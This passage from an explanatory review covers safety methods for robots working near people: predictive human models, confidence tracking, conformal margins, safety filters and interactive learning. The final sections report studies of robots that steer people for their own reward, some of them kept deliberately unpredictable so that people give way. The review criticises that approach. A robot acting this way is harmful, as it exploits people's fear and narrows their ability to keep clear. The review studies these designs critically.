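So an agent trained only with artificial partners doesn't always fail with people. Carrying is probably easier than cooking, because both partners hold the same rigid object and a separate planner chooses its path, which leaves less room for conflicting conventions. The samples are also tiny. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would split seven successes in ten trials as unevenly as 5 and 2 about one time in six.

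The researchers measured success, time and how much the object tilted. They didn't report how close the robot came to the person or how hard it pushed. A separate safeguard stops the robot's base if the measured clearance falls below 15 cm, regardless of what the robot has learned about its partner.

Other humanoid tests have similar limits. In *MATE* (2026), a robot trained on recordings with a simulated partner fetched a bottle in 9 of 10 simulated trials and 7 of 10 real ones, but only after the person had put it down and let go. In *Heave-Ho* (2026), the people who carried objects with the robot were on the research team and presumably knew what to expect, and the evaluation measured only task success.

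Predicting the partner has also helped robots meant to touch people. *VLM-Guided Contact Retargeting and Generative Partner Modeling for Humanoid-Human Interaction* (Shibata, Amaya and colleagues, 2026) trained a humanoid for hugs, handshakes and three other kinds of contact. During training, the robot had to predict its partner's past, present and future movement from its own camera, which often loses sight of a person at close range. In simulation, this helped it make the intended contacts in four of the five interactions. But the main measure was whether contact happened in roughly the right place, with a tolerance of up to 30 cm, so a hug tight enough to hurt could still pass.

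*HALO* (2026) uses a more useful measure for safety, which is how fast the robot keeps moving after its partner stops. When a person carrying a long object with a humanoid stopped without warning, the robot drifted on at 1.22 cm per second. If a worker's foot catches on a cable, that speed and how long the drift lasts matter more than how quickly the pair usually finishes.

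## Can a robot notice in time that its model is wrong?

A robot can check its model by comparing each prediction with what the person then does. When a prediction fails, as it does when a partner stops without warning, the robot can detect that its model no longer fits and leave more room. Pandya and Liu's controller does only part of this. It corrects the weights of its model after a missed prediction but doesn't directly widen its safety margin.

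Researchers have tried two main remedies. The robot can keep a running estimate of how well its model fits the person in front of it, or it can use conformal prediction, which sets the margin using past prediction errors.

### Model confidence as a running estimate

Fisac and colleagues use the noisily rational model, but their robot keeps re-estimating β while it works. It holds a belief over about ten possible values and updates it after each measurement of the person's movement, as it would a belief about their goal or type. Expected movements favour high values of β, while unexpected ones favour low values, which spread the robot's predictions over a wider range of movements. The robot doesn't have to work out why the person is behaving oddly, so it can update one number quickly instead of rebuilding the model.

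Suppose the robot starts out thinking β is equally likely to be 0.05 or 5 for the worker who values the left bin at −1 and the right bin at −2. The chance that the worker reaches right is 48.8% if β is 0.05 and 0.67% if β is 5, or about 25% overall. If the worker does reach right, the robot's belief that β is 0.05 rises from 50% to 98.6%, because that reach was 73 times as likely with the lower value. The predicted chance of another reach to the right then rises to 48%.

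The result depends heavily on what the robot saw before the surprise:

| Reaches so far | Belief in β = 0.05 | Predicted chance of right next |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 25% |
| One right | 98.6% | 48% |
| Ten left | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Ten left, then one right | 9% | 5% |
| Ten left, then two right | 88% | 43% |

After ten ordinary reaches, the robot needs two surprises to lose most of its confidence. If a worker who has been predictable all morning starts doing something different, the robot may therefore not react fully at first. Fisac and colleagues reduce this problem by letting the belief drift back towards even odds between measurements, so old evidence counts for less. If the belief moves a tenth of the way back before each reach, a single surprise raises the probability of the low value to about 89%, however long the worker has been predictable.

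The robot regains confidence more slowly than it loses it. A reach to the left is only about twice as likely under the high value as under the low one. Without any drift, a robot that starts from even odds and sees one reach to the right needs to see seven to the left before it considers the high value more likely. This imbalance is sensible near people, though it makes the robot somewhat less efficient after a harmless exception.

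### How wider predictions change the robot's path

The drone in Fisac and colleagues' work turns its belief into a map of where the person may be at each future moment. For every point on a possible path, it adds up the probability of all the positions where the person could touch the drone, allowing for the furthest the drone might stray from its plan. It rejects the point if the total is above 1%.

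At the bench, a 1% limit would let the arm work over the right bin only after ten reaches to the left (the third row of the table). One surprising reach raises the predicted chance to 5%, so the arm would then stay away. But it may already be over the right bin when that reach begins.

The 1% figure is also less strict than it looks. The robot should limit the chance of a collision anywhere along the path, but calculating that exactly takes too long. Fisac and colleagues instead use the highest chance at any single moment, which can't be more than the true total and may be much less. Suppose a person might cross the path at one of three moments, with a 0.8% chance of each. The total is 2.4%, but the drone accepts the path because its estimate is 0.8%, which is below the limit. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is optimistic, but argue that the drone can replan as the danger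 becomes clearer. That argument is reasonable for a drone several metres away, but weaker for an arm that is already close to a hand.

### The test with recorded walkers

To test the method, the team recorded 48 walks by 16 people in three settings. In the first, people walked straight to a goal that was in the robot's model. In the second, they had to avoid a coffee spill that wasn't in the model. In the third, they visited two goals that were in the model and then returned to the start, which wasn't one of the model's goals. The team replayed each walk while a simulated drone crossed the room, either updating β or fixing it at 0.05 or 10.

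| Setting | Closest distance to the person | Drone's travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Model complete | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
| Unknown spill | Larger with updated β | Shorter with updated β |
| Unknown goal | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter with updated β |

So updating β improved the distance in one of the three settings and did not worsen it in the other two. The walks were recordings, so the people in them could not react to the drone. The team also flew a real drone around a person, but only as a demonstration.

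The drone with β fixed at 0.05 came closer to people near the spill, which is odd because low confidence should make it cautious. One possible reason is that a low β predicts nearly random steps, which mostly cancel out. After 16 random steps, a person is typically about four steps from where they started, while someone walking straight is 16 steps away. A robot that predicts random steps may therefore give very little probability to the place that someone walking straight is about to reach.

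A weakness of this approach is that a low β makes the model's predictions vaguer but doesn't make them cover everything the person could do. The drone's model allows only standing still or walking at about 1 m/s, so it assigns running zero probability at every value of β. At the bench, a robot with only two bins in its model will never predict that the worker will bend down for a dropped screw, however low its confidence.

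### Falling back on the worst case

*Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) uses the human model only to narrow the set of movements covered by a worst-case calculation. The robot car normally guards against every movement the other car could physically make. When the model fits well, the robot car ignores movements with a predicted probability of 0.1% or less. When it fits badly, almost every movement stays above that limit, so the robot car goes back to guarding against nearly all of them.

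Their model also includes how people respond to the robot. It treats the encounter as a game in which the human driver is either a follower, who adjusts to the robot's plan, or a leader, who expects the robot to give way. The robot infers the driver's role and β together from the last two seconds of driving. If neither role explains the behaviour, β falls.

The team simulated cars merging at a roundabout, with 20 runs for each kind of driver. The table shows the average number of time steps in which the safety controller took over from the robot's planner.

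| Simulated driver | Always worst case | With model confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Plays the game well | 23.3 | 4.7 |
| Plays it imperfectly | 29.8 | 7.3 |
| Distracted, never changes speed or steering input | 42.1 | 41.7 |

With cooperative drivers, the safety controller took over about a fifth as often as in the worst-case version. When the driver was distracted, the robot lost confidence in its model and behaved almost exactly like the worst-case version. Neither version had a collision, but 20 runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 14%.

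The team then tested the method with each half removed. A robot that inferred the driver's role but not β collided with the distracted driver in 25% of runs, because it kept predicting a reaction that never came. A robot that estimated β but ignored the driver's reactions had no collisions, but its safety controller took over for 24.7 steps even with the most cooperative driver. Its model couldn't account for drivers who made room for it, so its confidence in the model never rose. A robot can therefore offset the risks of a poor model by tracking its confidence in that model, but it still needs a better model to be useful.

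Tian and colleagues also replayed 200 encounters between pairs of real cars. Their method classed fewer of them as unsafe than the worst-case method did, but it still classed some ordinary human driving as unsafe. Recorded cars can't respond to a robot, so the replays test how cautious the method is but provide little evidence about whether it prevents crashes.

### Has the person noticed the danger?

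A person can behave just as the model expects without having seen the robot. In *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans*, Amiri and Hosseinzadeh (2025) therefore have their robot estimate whether a person is "concerned" (aware of the robot and willing to help avoid a collision) or "unconcerned", which is a narrower estimate than model confidence. Both types want to reach a goal with little effort, but only the concerned type also tries to keep away from the robot.

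The robot considers 25 possible combinations of speed and direction. It assumes that people choose the best action for their type half the time and choose any of the 25 at random the other half. An action that is best for a concerned person has a probability of 52% (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 25) if the person is concerned, but only 2% if they are unconcerned and a different action would be best. One step aside therefore raises the robot's belief that the person is concerned from 50% to 96%.

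However, the two types often behave the same way. While the robot is far away, both walk straight towards their goal, and the belief stays at 50%. If the robot only watches, the most useful evidence tends to come late, when the two are close enough for a concerned person to start moving aside. *Toward Safe and Efficient Human-Robot Interaction via Behavior-Driven Danger Signaling* (2021) introduced the idea of danger awareness. Because a person's path may not reveal enough, its robot gives a danger signal to prompt a more informative response.

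The belief also stays at 50% if the person does something that neither type would do, because the action has a probability of 2% under both. So this method can detect inattention, but it can't detect that its description of people is wrong. For example, a worker might see the arm, know the danger, and still reach past it to save a falling housing.

In the experiment, a small mobile robot and a person moved towards their goals on crossing paths. The robot told the two types apart and, by the paper's measure, deviated 62% more from its shortest path when the person was unconcerned. The test was gentle, as the robot moved at no more than 0.1 m/s in each direction. The whole system updated only twice a second, so someone walking at 1.6 m/s would cover 80 cm between updates.

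### Faster inference

A robot that tracks several people, each with many possible goals and values of β, has a lot to calculate. Lu and colleagues sped this up by simulating 8,192 walkers per person instead of doing the full calculation. Each walker draws a goal and a value of β from the robot's current belief, then takes random steps according to the noisily rational formula. The robot counts how many walkers end up in each part of the room. A graphics processor can move all the walkers at once.

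One prediction for one person took about 8 milliseconds, so the robot could make roughly 125 a second. That was 300 times as fast as a plain version on an ordinary processor, but only about 29 times as fast as an optimised version on the same processor. With five people in the room and a display running, the rate fell to 11 a second, which was still fast enough for a robot moving at an average of 0.7 m/s.

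The team still saw near misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and to people who didn't behave as the model predicted. Faster calculation can't correct either problem. A camera that measures positions 30 times a second supplies new evidence only every 33 milliseconds, however fast the processor is.

Some of the team's practical choices also make the robot less cautious. Their planner penalises a position only if the chance of a collision there is at least 10%, ten times the limit Fisac and colleagues used. And because predictions for several people filled most of the free space, the team excluded fast movement from the predictions for anyone the camera saw standing still. This let the robot keep going, but its predictions no longer account for a person who is standing still and suddenly starts to run.

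### Margins from past errors

Conformal prediction doesn't need a theory of how people choose. Suppose engineers record 19 reaches and measure how far the hand was from its predicted position each time. Sorted by size, the errors in centimetres are:

1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 14

For a margin that holds 90% of the time, the rule is to add one to the number of recordings, multiply by 0.9 and round up. Here that gives 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the margin is the 18th smallest error, 9 cm. If the next reach is comparable to the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking. Only the top two places are beyond the margin, so the chance of exceeding it is 2 in 20, or 10%.

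This works for any predictor and any shape of error distribution, which is a big advantage over margins that assume a bell curve. But a high target requires a lot of data. With only 19 errors, the margin for 99% would have to be the 20th smallest, which doesn't exist, so the only valid margin is infinite. Engineers need at least 99 recordings for 99% and at least 9,999 for the 99.99% that Thumm and colleagues wanted.

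The 90% is also an average over possible sets of recordings. The engineers may, by bad luck, have recorded unusually easy reaches. With 19 recordings, there is about an 8% chance that the resulting margin holds less than 80% of the time. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) accounts for this with a stricter guarantee that applies to the particular recordings a robot has.

The guarantee also does not apply separately to each kind of movement. If one reach in twenty is a lunge, a margin that covers 95% of ordinary reaches and no lunges still covers just over 90% of all reaches. The recorded errors would support a claimed rate of 90%, even though the margin would fail every time someone lunged.

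### Conformal risk control with barrier functions

A margin around the hand treats every direction alike, but a prediction error matters only if it makes the robot's next command unsafe. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures prediction errors by their effect on the safety rule. Its filter uses a control barrier function, which limits how fast the robot may approach a person. For each command, the robot calculates how much slack the rule would leave, meaning how far the command would stay within the limit, if the person moved as predicted. Once the person has moved, the robot can calculate the actual slack. The error is the difference between the two.

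*Conformal risk control* then chooses the smallest margin that keeps the average excess below a limit, where the excess is how far an error goes beyond the margin. Suppose five past errors were 0, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6. With a margin of 0.2, only the last error is too large, by 0.4, so the average excess is 0.08. To bring it down to 0.01, the margin has to be 0.55. The full method also gives more weight to recent errors and adds a correction for small samples. Unlike ordinary conformal prediction, it accounts for how badly a margin fails as well as how often.

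The team calculated such margins from simulated encounters and trained a small neural network to choose one for each situation. They compared the filter in simulation with one that had no margin and one that had a fixed margin. The crowd results come from 500 runs and the head-on results from 100.

| Test | Filter | Runs with a collision | Runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd | No margin | 38.8% | 96.4% |
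| Crowd | Fixed margin | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| Crowd | Adjusted margin | 3.0% | 84.8% |
| One person, head-on | No margin | 16% | 100% |
| One person, head-on | Fixed margin | 0% | 14% |
| One person, head-on | Adjusted margin | 2% | 78% |

Adjusting the margin gave the best compromise. In the head-on test, the fixed margin prevented every collision, but mostly by keeping the robot from making much progress.

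The team aimed for 99% safety at each time step and acknowledges that the robot didn't achieve it, partly because the network's margins are imperfect. The algorithm that runs on the robot also leaves out a term that the proof adds to the margin. To turn an average excess of 0.01 into a 99% probability, the proof adds 0.01 ÷ 0.01 = 1. With the team's barrier function, this alone would raise the required distance between a motionless robot and a motionless person from 1 m to 1.41 m. As with Pandya and Liu's 99.7%, even a true 99% per step wouldn't mean 99% over a whole run.

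The network adjusts the margin to the situation, but it doesn't detect wrong predictions. Its inputs are the positions and speeds of the robot and the person, the distance between them, the predicted slack and the time, but not how wrong the latest predictions were. The margin therefore grows in situations that were hard to predict in training, but it may stay small when a person does something new in a situation that was easy to predict.

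### When past errors stop being comparable

All these margins assume that future errors will be comparable to past ones. This assumption is called *exchangeability*, and it means that shuffling the old and new errors would not change how probable they are. Rahaman (2026) notes in *When Environments Shift* that conformal guarantees for robots hold only if the robot works in surroundings that match those in the recordings. At the bench, new workers, different bins or the end of a long shift could break the assumption.

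The robot can also make the margin unreliable by causing covariate shift itself. Engineers usually record people near a robot that doesn't yet use the margin, and adding it changes how the robot moves and how people respond.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, simulated a car that predicted a pedestrian would keep walking at the same velocity, but the simulated pedestrian also moved away from the car. A margin of about 54 cm, set once, should have contained the pedestrian's whole path 90% of the time. It almost never did, and the margin had to be about 78 cm to meet that target. The broken guarantee may have been much less dangerous than it sounds, because the pedestrian was moving away from the car, but it would be much more dangerous if a person stepped toward the car instead.

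The error can go in either direction. Binny and Dixit simulated vehicles that avoid one another and compared a margin set once with margins that they recalculated after each change in the robot's behaviour:

| Simulation | Intended misses | Margin set once | Recalculated | Recalculated, with a retrained predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles | 15% | 0.3% | 12.35% | 4.1% |
| Three vehicles | 10% | 40.4% | 11.03% | 7.1% |

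The original margin was far too large with two vehicles, where the robot sometimes got stuck, and far too small with three. An engineer with only the original recordings couldn't have known which would happen. Recalculating the margin helped in both cases, but in the three-vehicle simulation without retraining, the margins began to change again when the team ran more rounds.

Recalculating also leaves a gap, because each new margin comes from encounters with the previous version of the robot. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues close the gap by limiting how quickly the margin can shrink:

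new margin = (margin measured from the latest errors + κ × old margin) ÷ (1 + κ)

κ is an upper limit on how much a change in the margin can change the errors, through the robot's behaviour and people's response to it. Suppose the robot starts with a cautious margin of 2 m, the latest errors require a margin of 0.6 m, and κ is 0.5. The new margin is (0.6 + 1) ÷ 1.5, or 1.07 m. If the errors stay small, the margin gets closer to 0.6 m over the following rounds. When the errors require a larger margin than the current one, a second formula raises the margin above the required value.

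This kept the simulated pedestrian inside the predicted region at the intended rate. The method requires a safe initial margin and a large enough κ. Small changes in the robot's movement must also cause only small changes in the person's, which is doubtful for someone who startles. The team ran each version of the car 1,000 times before updating it, which is easy in simulation but slow with real pedestrians.

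A robot can also check its model without changing its margin. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) suggests comparing each new error with the old ones as it arrives. In the example with 19 reaches, a new error of 20 cm would be the largest of 20, which happens by chance one time in 20. The next two errors would both exceed all 19 by chance one time in 210, and the next three would one time in 1,540. This kind of monitor needs no list of goals or types, so it can detect a person whom no model anticipated. But it takes several bad predictions to be sure, and each time, the person was somewhere the robot didn't expect.

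### Whether the evidence comes before contact

Model confidence usually reacts faster than such a monitor because it can use every measured centimetre of a movement, while a margin calibrated on whole reaches gets one new error per reach. Model confidence is therefore better for detecting that this particular person is behaving oddly now. Conformal prediction is better for setting a sensible margin before anything odd has happened, and it uses measured past errors, including those that no value of β can describe.

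*A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (2019) calculates the shortest and longest time a robot might have to watch someone before it can tell two kinds of behaviour apart. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* (2021) explains how a planner could use the longest time. The planner would guard against every possibility until that time had passed, and only then rely on what it had learned.

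In the two-bin example, a single reach to the right could be enough for the robot to notice that its model is wrong. But there is no limit to how many reaches it might take, because a worker with a β of 0.05 still goes left 51% of the time. Watching someone behave normally therefore can't establish that they will continue to do so. About one such worker in 28 will go left five times in a row, and a robot that started from even odds will then be 96% sure that β is 5.

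Even a clear sign may come too late. The example arm needs 0.4 s to react and stop, and a hand moving at 1.6 m/s covers 64 cm in that time. Any time the robot spends noticing the problem adds to the distance:

| Measurements per second | Measurements needed | Distance the hand covers before the arm stops |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.44 m |
| 20 | 3 | 0.88 m |
| 30 | 3 | 0.80 m |
| Instant detection | – | 0.64 m |

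The worker's hand starts only half a metre from the bin, so if the arm is already there at full speed, the robot can't react in time even if it detects its model's error instantly. It can use the evidence from the first surprising reach only to protect the worker during the next one.

A robot has more time on an open floor. In Fisac and colleagues' experiment, the walkers began to curve around the spill while the drone could still change course, which may explain why model confidence helped there. At the bench, the arm has to move more slowly to gain that time. At 0.25 m/s, it reacts and stops in 0.175 s, while the hand covers 28 cm. That leaves about 0.14 s to notice that the hand is going to the wrong bin, or roughly four images from a camera that takes 30 a second.

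## Can a robot learn by interacting without endangering or steering the person?

An arm that moves slowly near a worker has more time to detect a wrong prediction, but a better model would make fewer wrong predictions. The hardest part to improve is the model of how the worker reacts to the arm, because recordings of people without a robot present don't contain those reactions. Gonzales and colleagues, for instance, trained their predictor on pedestrians with no robot nearby, although their theory allows for a model that includes the robot's actions. The arm has to come close enough to the worker to cause these reactions before it can observe them, but the safety filter limits how close it can come.

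### Approaching, ignoring and avoiding uncertainty

Pandya and Liu simulated this conflict with three robots that differ only in the commands they pass to the safety filter. The neutral robot heads for its own goal and learns from what it observes along the way. The seeking robot picks the command that should maximize its uncertainty about the weights of its human model two steps later, which leads it into situations it has learned little about. The avoiding robot picks the command that should minimize that uncertainty.

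All three started with wrong weights and corrected them by recursive least squares. The table shows how often the filter intervened in 100 time steps, averaged over ten starting positions.

| What the robot had to learn | Seeking | Neutral | Avoiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the person moves towards a goal | 4.6 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| How the person reacts to the robot | 19.7 | 6.3 | 0.9 |
| Both | 13.2 | 7.0 | 4.5 |
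| Last layer of a neural network | 7.2 | 4.2 | 4.6 |

When the robot had to learn only how the person moves towards a goal, its strategy made no difference, because the person shows this wherever the robot is. When it had to learn how the person reacts to it, the avoiding robot soon made the most accurate predictions, because it had moved so far away that it barely affected the person, and it already knew how an undisturbed person moves.

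Pandya and Liu then froze each model and tested it in new interactions where the robot headed for its goal. The avoiding robot's model was now the worst and the seeking robot's the best. Small recent errors can therefore be misleading. A robot that used them to judge its model would place the most trust in the avoiding robot's, which would fail as soon as the robot had to work close to someone.

The filter made the learned models of people's reactions slightly worse, especially the seeking robot's, because it kept that robot away from the places where it would have learned most. The size of this effect depended on how strongly the robot repelled the simulated person. The strength of the repulsion was roughly γ ÷ distance, where γ is a constant. With γ at 30, the repulsion had almost disappeared at the edge of the zone that the filter keeps clear, so the robot could learn about it only inside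 the zone, where the filter didn't let it go. With γ at 70, the person felt the same repulsion 2.3 times as far away, so the robot could observe clear reactions from outside the zone, and the filter no longer made the model significantly worse.

At the bench, a robot arm could safely learn how a worker reacts if they lean away while it is still a metre off. It most needs to learn the reactions of a worker who ignores it until it almost touches them, but it could not do that safely.

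With a better model, the filter should also allow the robot more freedom to move. With γ at 70, the filter allowed the seeking robot more freedom than the neutral one, but with γ at 30 it didn't. So in these simulations, exploring near the person increased the robot's freedom only if the person reacted from far enough away.

The results are a weak basis for trying this with a real worker. No real people took part, and Pandya and Liu had yet to make the seeking and avoiding calculations fast enough to run in real time. The filter also calculates its margin from the model the robot is trying to correct, and the seeking robot relied on the filter in about a fifth of its steps.

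### How quickly a robot could learn

Before a robot learns near people, its designer can calculate which estimates of them it might form. *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online* treats the learning as a *dynamical system*, a system whose state changes over time according to a fixed rule. A robot arm's state is its position and speed, which change with motor commands. When a robot is learning about a person, the state also includes its current estimate of that person, which changes with the person's actions. Engineers can therefore calculate which estimates the robot can reach, and how soon, with the same methods they use for an arm's positions.

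Suppose the arm must reach 90% confidence about which of two types of gearbox the worker is building, and a different bin is better by 1 for each type. With β = 1 and even starting odds, three reaches in a row to the better bin are enough. But each reach to the other bin cancels one of them, and if the worker alternated between the bins, the arm's confidence in either type would never rise above 73%.

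The longest possible learning time is therefore infinite unless the designer rules out some behaviour. The paper excludes actions that are too improbable for someone with the person's true goal, so its guarantee depends on the limit the designer sets. If the limit is 30%, the analysis assumes the worker never chooses the worse bin, which has a probability of 27%, and the robot needs three reaches. If the limit is 25%, the worker can choose that bin, and the robot may never learn.

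The paper's main test simulated a robot car turning left across the path of an oncoming car, which might go straight or turn. One version of the robot guarded against both possibilities for 0.33 seconds, then committed to the likelier one. A second version did the same, but waited for the longest time it could need to become 90% sure. A third guarded against both throughout. The table shows averages, and a negative gap means the cars overlapped.

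| When the robot commits | Starting belief | Distance left to its goal | Smallest gap between cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 6.88 m | 0.73 m |
| After 0.33 s | Correct | 5.13 m | 0.19 m |
| After 0.33 s | Even | 6.10 m | −0.76 m |
| After 0.33 s | Wrong | 5.13 m | −1.55 m |
| After the longest learning time | Correct | 2.33 m | 0.58 m |
| After the longest learning time | Even | 3.42 m | 0.55 m |
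| After the longest learning time | Wrong | 5.25 m | 0.54 m |

With the calculated time, the gap hardly depended on the robot's initial belief, and the robot still got closer to its goal than the version that never committed. However, the gap varied so much between runs that an average of 0.55 m doesn't rule out collisions. The 0.33 seconds was also deliberately uninformed, so it was easy to improve on.

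The same method can calculate the shortest time in which a robot could detect that its model is wrong. In a simulated bookshop, the robot expected a person to walk to the door at 0.6 m/s. The shortest time it could take to become 90% sure that the person wasn't doing this ranged from 0.9 seconds in open space to 2.7 seconds in a cramped corner, where the few available moves fit either explanation. In 2.7 seconds the person could walk 1.6 m. The paper concludes that robots should be more careful around people in confined spaces, and a crowded workbench probably counts as one.

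The robot's first guess also affects how quickly it learns. In another test, the robot had to learn how much a person cares about avoiding obstacles compared with reaching their goal. If it first assumed that they cared mostly about avoiding obstacles, it took about 4.7 seconds to learn that they cared mostly about the goal, because the person first had to walk around obstacles, which looked like a wish to avoid them. From a more goal-directed first guess, the robot could learn any of the tested preferences in less than 2.2 seconds. A designer may therefore prefer a first guess that the robot can correct quickly, even if another is more likely to be right.

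Designers can also change how the robot learns. In *StROL*, Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023) treat the person's true preferences as the equilibrium of the learning system and design the learning rule to make this equilibrium stable. The robot's estimate then tends to return to the true preferences after a clumsy or noisy action throws it off.

These methods don't help if the robot can't represent the true explanation for the person's behavior. The dissertation *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* therefore adds a monitor that estimates whether any further learning could make the model fit the person.

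### Steering a shared task

A robot can learn faster by steering the person into a situation where people with different goals would act differently. Ghose and colleagues call this a *critical decision point*. For each pair of goals, their robot compares the actions it would expect from the person, then adds up the differences across all pairs.

Suppose two types of gearbox need the same four screws and then different shafts. While the worker places the screws, the arm learns nothing about the type. If the arm helps with the screws, the worker chooses a shaft sooner. Say a worker building the first type takes the short shaft 90% of the time, and one building the second type takes it 20% of the time. The difference between these probabilities is 0.7. If the worker takes the short shaft, the arm's belief in the first type rises from 50% to 82%.

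The robot weighs what a move would reveal about the person's goal against progress on the task. Otherwise it might make many moves that reveal the goal but don't help the person reach it. In a cooking task with up to 30 possible meals and in a game of hide-and-seek, Ghose and colleagues' robot inferred people's goals earlier and more accurately than the comparison methods did. But the method assumes that the person and robot take turns, and a worker and a robot arm at a busy bench rarely do.

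A robot can also steer people so that it finishes its own work sooner. In *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games*, Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy (2024) simulated a person and a robot arm reaching for objects on a table with two mugs and two bottles. The simulated person wants to take a different kind of object than the robot takes. If both are going for a bottle and the robot makes its choice clear, the person switches to a mug and moves out of the way.

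The robot learns to use this response in three steps:

1. A neural network predicts several ways the person might move in the next second, given the robot's plan for the next two seconds.
2. The software discards the improbable movements and uses the rest to set limits on what the person may do.
3. In simulation, the robot practises reaching an object without a collision, while an opponent controls the person's arm within those limits and tries to stop it.

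This is a *reach-avoid game*. The robot should steer the person only when it could still reach some object safely against the opponent's best play. As in the earlier *Deception Game* (2023), the planner accounts for how the robot's beliefs will change as well as where both arms will be, so it can prepare for a person who turns out not to respond. Describing the situation takes 39 numbers, too many for an exact solution, so the team trained neural networks to approximate one. As a result, the robot has no strict guarantee.

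The table shows the results of 1,000 trials with each method. A trial counted as incomplete if the robot hadn't reached an object within 15 seconds.

| Method | Collisions | Completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| Safety filter | 19.1% | 52.3% | 8.9 s |
| Guards against any movement | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Prediction ignores the robot's plan | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
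| Prediction uses the robot's plan | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

The safety filter, the same kind that Pandya and Liu used, did badly because the team had tuned its safety index by hand. The filter sometimes required more force than the arm's motors could produce.

Steering saved 0.6 seconds per reach compared with a prediction that ignored the robot's plan. Its slightly higher collision rate could be due to chance. The robot that guarded against any movement finished 97% of its trials and was only 0.7 seconds slower. It didn't freeze as a worst-case arm at the gearbox bench would, perhaps because the simulated robot was stronger than the person and could choose among four objects. In this task, a detailed model of the person's reactions saved the robot some time but had little other benefit.

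Most of the robot's extra freedom came when the person wasn't changing their mind. Pandya and colleagues measured the limits on a scale where 20 covers every movement the person could make. Including the robot's plan in the prediction narrowed the limits from about 12.5 to 8, but only from about 13.7 to 12.8 around the moments when the person switched objects.

### When the expected response doesn't come

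Pandya and colleagues also tested the steering robot with two kinds of simulated people absent from its training data. One kind was stubborn and never switched objects. With this kind, the collision rate stayed about the same, at 1.8%, and the average time rose only to 2.0 seconds. In one example, the robot first tried to make the person switch, then backed off after a few steps and took another object. This probably worked because the limits in the game still allowed for someone who kept going.

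The other simulated person always went for whatever the robot seemed to be going for. Collisions doubled to 3.8% because this behaviour was the opposite of what the network had learned. Pandya and colleagues suggest switching, when predictions become poor, to the robot that guards against any movement, which is the same idea as tracking model confidence.

A person who hasn't noticed the arm would probably behave like the stubborn one, so the robot should check for this before trying to steer anyone, for instance with Amiri and Hosseinzadeh's awareness estimate. The experiment involved no real people, and none of the simulated ones startled, stumbled or got tired. Even at the 1.9% collision rate, an arm that made 1,000 reaches in a shift would hit someone about 19 times. That is far too often at a bench, so the arm would still need a limit on its force.

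### People who get used to the robot

The reach-avoid game also assumes that people's responses follow the same pattern each time. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) tested a similar assumption in a driving simulation. A robot car earned more reward the more it slowed the person's car. It chose its moves by predicting how an ideal driver would respond, and it treated every encounter as if it were the first.

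Forty-five people chose online whether to yield to a robot car or pass it, and ten others drove with a steering wheel and pedals. Each participant met the car 36 times on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. At first, the car often made people slow down or yield. By the end, the online participants passed it significantly more often, and the ten drivers got significantly farther along the road. The drivers had practised beforehand until they scored like experts, so better driving skill probably doesn't explain the change.

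Sagheb and colleagues then tried making the robot harder to predict. A drone had to cross the path of people carrying blocks across a room. Its reward included a bonus for keeping people unsure whether avoiding them was one of its goals, so it sometimes gave way early and sometimes late. Eleven people crossed paths with it 25 times and with a predictable drone 25 times. The unpredictable drone spent significantly less time backing away from them.

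In a final experiment, 20 people drove alongside three versions of the robot car, 60 times each. The version that modelled how people's strategies change over time kept slowing them down, but the original car with random noise added to its actions did not. The new version also had fewer collisions than the others at the intersection, though on the highway it had about as many as the noisy one. People found the new version harder to predict and felt that they had to change their own driving more.

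It is worrying for a robot to keep its influence by being unpredictable, because people who can't tell whether it will stop may give way out of fear and can't reliably keep clear of it. Some of the same researchers later addressed this problem in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues, 2026), which reports that the unpredictability of earlier methods narrows safety margins and reduces trust.

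Their own robot car keeps two estimates of the driver. One is how much the driver currently cares about making progress compared with staying safe, which can change within seconds. The other is whether the driver thinks the robot is assertive or defensive, which changes slowly over many encounters. The planner then minimises a weighted sum:

cost = w × loss of influence + (1 − w) × loss of trust

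At w = 1 the robot tries only to keep its influence, and at w = 0 only to be predictable. In a user study, this robot performed about as well as the deliberately unpredictable ones, and participants trusted it significantly more. With real vehicles, it merged successfully in ten repeated encounters with a driver.

Mun and colleagues also point out that people exploit predictably defensive robots, for instance by not letting a hesitant car merge. At the gearbox bench, a worker who has learned that the arm always stops may start reaching across it without looking. That wastes time and brings their hand closer to the arm more often than in the recordings from their first week, so the engineers would need to recheck the margins with experienced workers. Making the arm less predictable would be a poor remedy, because workers avoid the arm partly by anticipating what it will do.

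### When steering is acceptable

Sagheb and colleagues call a robot influential if it makes a person behave differently and earns more reward as a result. Their definition doesn't mention whether the person benefits. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) argues that influence may be acceptable if it serves the person's own goals, is transparent and leaves them informed and free to refuse. Influence becomes manipulation when it exploits people's thoughts or feelings mainly to benefit the system or its designers.

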